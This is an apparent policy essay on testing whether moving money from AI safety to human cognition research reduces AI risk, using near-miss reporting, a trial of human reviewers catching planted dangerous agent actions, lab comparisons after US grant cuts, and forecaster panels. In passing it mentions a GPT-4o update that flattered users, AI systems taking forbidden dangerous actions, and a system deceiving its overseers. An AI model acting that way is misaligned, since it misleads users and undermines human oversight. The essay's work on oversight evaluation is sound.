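A good decision can undo harm from AI, as when OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, but nobody could undo a catastrophe. One company's caution may also achieve little if a rival releases a similar system a month later.

Near misses are the closest thing to a direct measure of the risk from AI. Governments could require AI companies to report every case in which a system took a dangerous action that someone had forbidden, along with who noticed it and how. Researchers could then check whether companies whose staff do better on tests of judgement have fewer serious cases for the same amount of AI use. Companies with alert staff will find and report more of their cases, so outside inspectors would have to search a random sample of records at every company. Even then, fewer near misses would mean a lower risk of catastrophe only if near misses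 and catastrophes have similar causes.

### A trial for people who oversee AI

A randomised trial could test whether training improves decisions about AI. Suppose that 900 people who review AI systems' work for companies or governments agree to take part. Researchers randomly divide them into three equal groups:

- One takes a course on judging AI output, with practice on real models' past mistakes.
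- Another spends the same number of hours on an unrelated course.
- The last gets better checking software that costs as much as the training.

Six months later, everyone reviews 1,000 actions by AI agents, including ten dangerous ones that the researchers planted. The main result is the share of dangerous actions people catch for a given number of false alarms, because a reviewer who flags everything will catch everything. If reviewers' true catch rates have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, a study with groups of 300 would have about an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gain. The researchers could also give teams the safety evidence on a small model with a hidden fault and ask whether they would release the model.

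If the trained reviewers did better than both other groups, the result would favour moving money from safety tools to training. If they did better than the group with the unrelated course but not the group with the software, training would work but safety tools would be the better purchase. The result would count against training if the gain was gone after six months, or if people improved only on the kinds of mistake the course covered.

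The trial could make training look better than it is. Researchers can plant only the faults they think of, and a system that deceives its overseers may do something they did not anticipate. The reviewers also know they are being tested, so they may pay more attention than usual. A good result would support only the kind of training in the trial, not brain atlases or embryo selection.

If each person spent 20 hours on the trial at $150 an hour, the rate human researchers earned in the comparison with AI agents, their time would cost $2.7 million. That is a small amount compared with the $100 million that would otherwise be moved without evidence from the trial.

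### Comparing laboratories after the cuts

The recent cuts to American science have created a natural experiment. Researchers could compare laboratories that lost their funding with similar ones that kept it to see what the lost work had been contributing to AI safety.

*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) is a good model for this kind of evidence. It examines NIH grants that the agency renewed, some of them more than 30 days late. Every laboratory won its renewal, so the quality of the work is unlikely to explain the results. In laboratories with only one such grant, a delay made staff three percentage points more likely to stop working in the United States, an increase of about 40%. About half of those people appear to have left the country for good. In laboratories with several grants, a delay had no effect on employment. In *Science, Interrupted*,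 Tham found that affected laboratories cut their spending by more than 90% in the worst month.

For the cognition laboratories that gained funding, researchers would count how many of their methods for improving human judgement AI safety teams adopted, how many of their papers AI developers cited, and how many of their staff joined AI companies. They would make the same counts for AI safety laboratories that lost grants, then compare the gains and losses per dollar.

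Moving money to research on human cognition would look better if cuts to that research led safety teams to lose more useful methods per dollar cut than cuts to AI safety research did. It would look worse if the cuts to cognition research took away nothing that safety teams had been using. If those cuts mainly left AI developers with fewer new ideas to borrow, the cognition research had probably been raising the risk from AI.

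Comparable laboratories are hard to find. Oliveira, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers’ demographic groups*, counted 2,291 grants that NIH ended between February and August 2025, with $2.45 billion still unspent. Harvard and the University of California held nearly half of them, and the cuts hit young researchers and women especially hard. Oliveira and colleagues say that measuring the lasting effects would require data on grants that continued. Matching Harvard laboratories with similar ones at universities that escaped the cuts would help, but Harvard can support its scientists in ways that a poorer university can't.

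It is also hard to say which researchers were unaffected by the administration's changes. Courts and Congress stopped many of them, according to the Brennan Center, but the continuing uncertainty makes long-term research hard to plan. The Transmitter reports that NSF's social science directorate was not replacing programme officers who left, so the damage there extends to whole fields. A study may need to use British psychologists as the comparison group.

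Scientists who kept their money may have changed their work too. *Science under Threat* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) studied economists after newspapers published a list of words that US agencies were flagging in grant applications. At universities that relied heavily on federal money, the share of papers using flagged words about gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points relative to other American universities. The fall extended to papers without federal funding, which suggests self-censorship. These universities showed no particular drop in the number of papers, so counting papers alone would have missed the change.

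Even a perfect comparison would measure the damage from a sudden cut, which may be larger than the benefit from an equal increase. It would also come too early to measure the effects of basic research. If a discovery takes twenty years to affect how people handle AI, we would learn very little from finding no difference after three years.

### Asking forecasters about the money

Forecasting is the only one of the three tests that covers the whole path from money to risk. Researchers would ask a panel to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 with no extra spending, and with an extra $1 billion for AI safety, for training overseers, for basic brain research or for amplification. The panel should include safety researchers, cognitive scientists and superforecasters who work in neither field.

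Researchers should ask every forecaster about every case rather than show each case to a different group. Forecasters disagree widely about AI risk, and $1 billion may change it by only half a percentage point. If their estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting that difference between separate groups would take about 25,000 people per group. Asking everyone about every case removes most of the disagreement, because only the differences between a person's own answers matter. If those differences have a standard deviation of two points, 125 people would be enough.

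The wording of the question put to forecasters also matters. Governments that spend heavily on research into human judgement probably take AI seriously in other ways too, so forecasters may expect less risk for reasons unrelated to the money. Researchers should therefore tell forecasters that a donor will toss a coin to decide whether to fund the research, so that the funding doesn't depend on how seriously governments take AI.

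The result would favour the shift if most forecasters, including those with no stake in either field, expected cognition research to reduce the risk more than safety research would. It would count against the shift if only cognitive scientists expected this, or if many forecasters expected amplification to raise the risk.

A large panel can measure average opinion precisely, but that opinion can still be wrong, and nobody can score a forecast about extinction. The researchers should therefore add questions that will have answers within a few years, such as whether the trained reviewers will outperform the untrained ones or how many AI papers will cite a new brain atlas. They could then check whether the people who answered correctly also favour the shift. Accuracy on short-term questions is better evidence of a forecaster's reliability than a job title, though it may not carry over to long-term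 questions.

### The same standard for AI safety

AI safety spending depends on similar steps. Money must produce research, the research must produce methods or rules that work, companies and governments must adopt them, and adoption must lower the risk. The study in which AI agents repaired known faults is good evidence that money can buy methods that work on small models. It doesn't show that a company would use those methods on its most capable system, or that using them would prevent a catastrophe.

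The decision depends on whether *c* is larger than *s*, so both estimates should meet the same standard of evidence. Either side can skew the comparison by demanding more evidence from the other. A safety researcher who wants proof that cognition research lowers existential risk can't prove the same of her own grants. An advocate of amplification may reject alignment research because nobody has shown that it works on superintelligence, but nobody has shown that enhanced people could align a superintelligence either. Each of the three tests therefore includes safety spending as a comparison.

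If the evidence for and against the shift were equally strong, a government should leave the money where it is. Moving it would break up working laboratories, and many of the people who left would not return. The same caution would apply to moving money from research on human cognition to AI safety.

Some of the most ambitious projects on both sides can't be tested in a trial. Nobody can randomly assign countries to sign a treaty halting AI, or wait until 2050 to see what enhanced children do. Instead of requiring a trial, which would rule out both, a funder could ask each project's team to name something that should happen within three years if the plan is working, such as a polygenic score reaching a stated accuracy among siblings, or two rival governments letting inspectors into each other's data centres. If it doesn't happen, the funder should stop paying unless it has a very good reason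 to continue.
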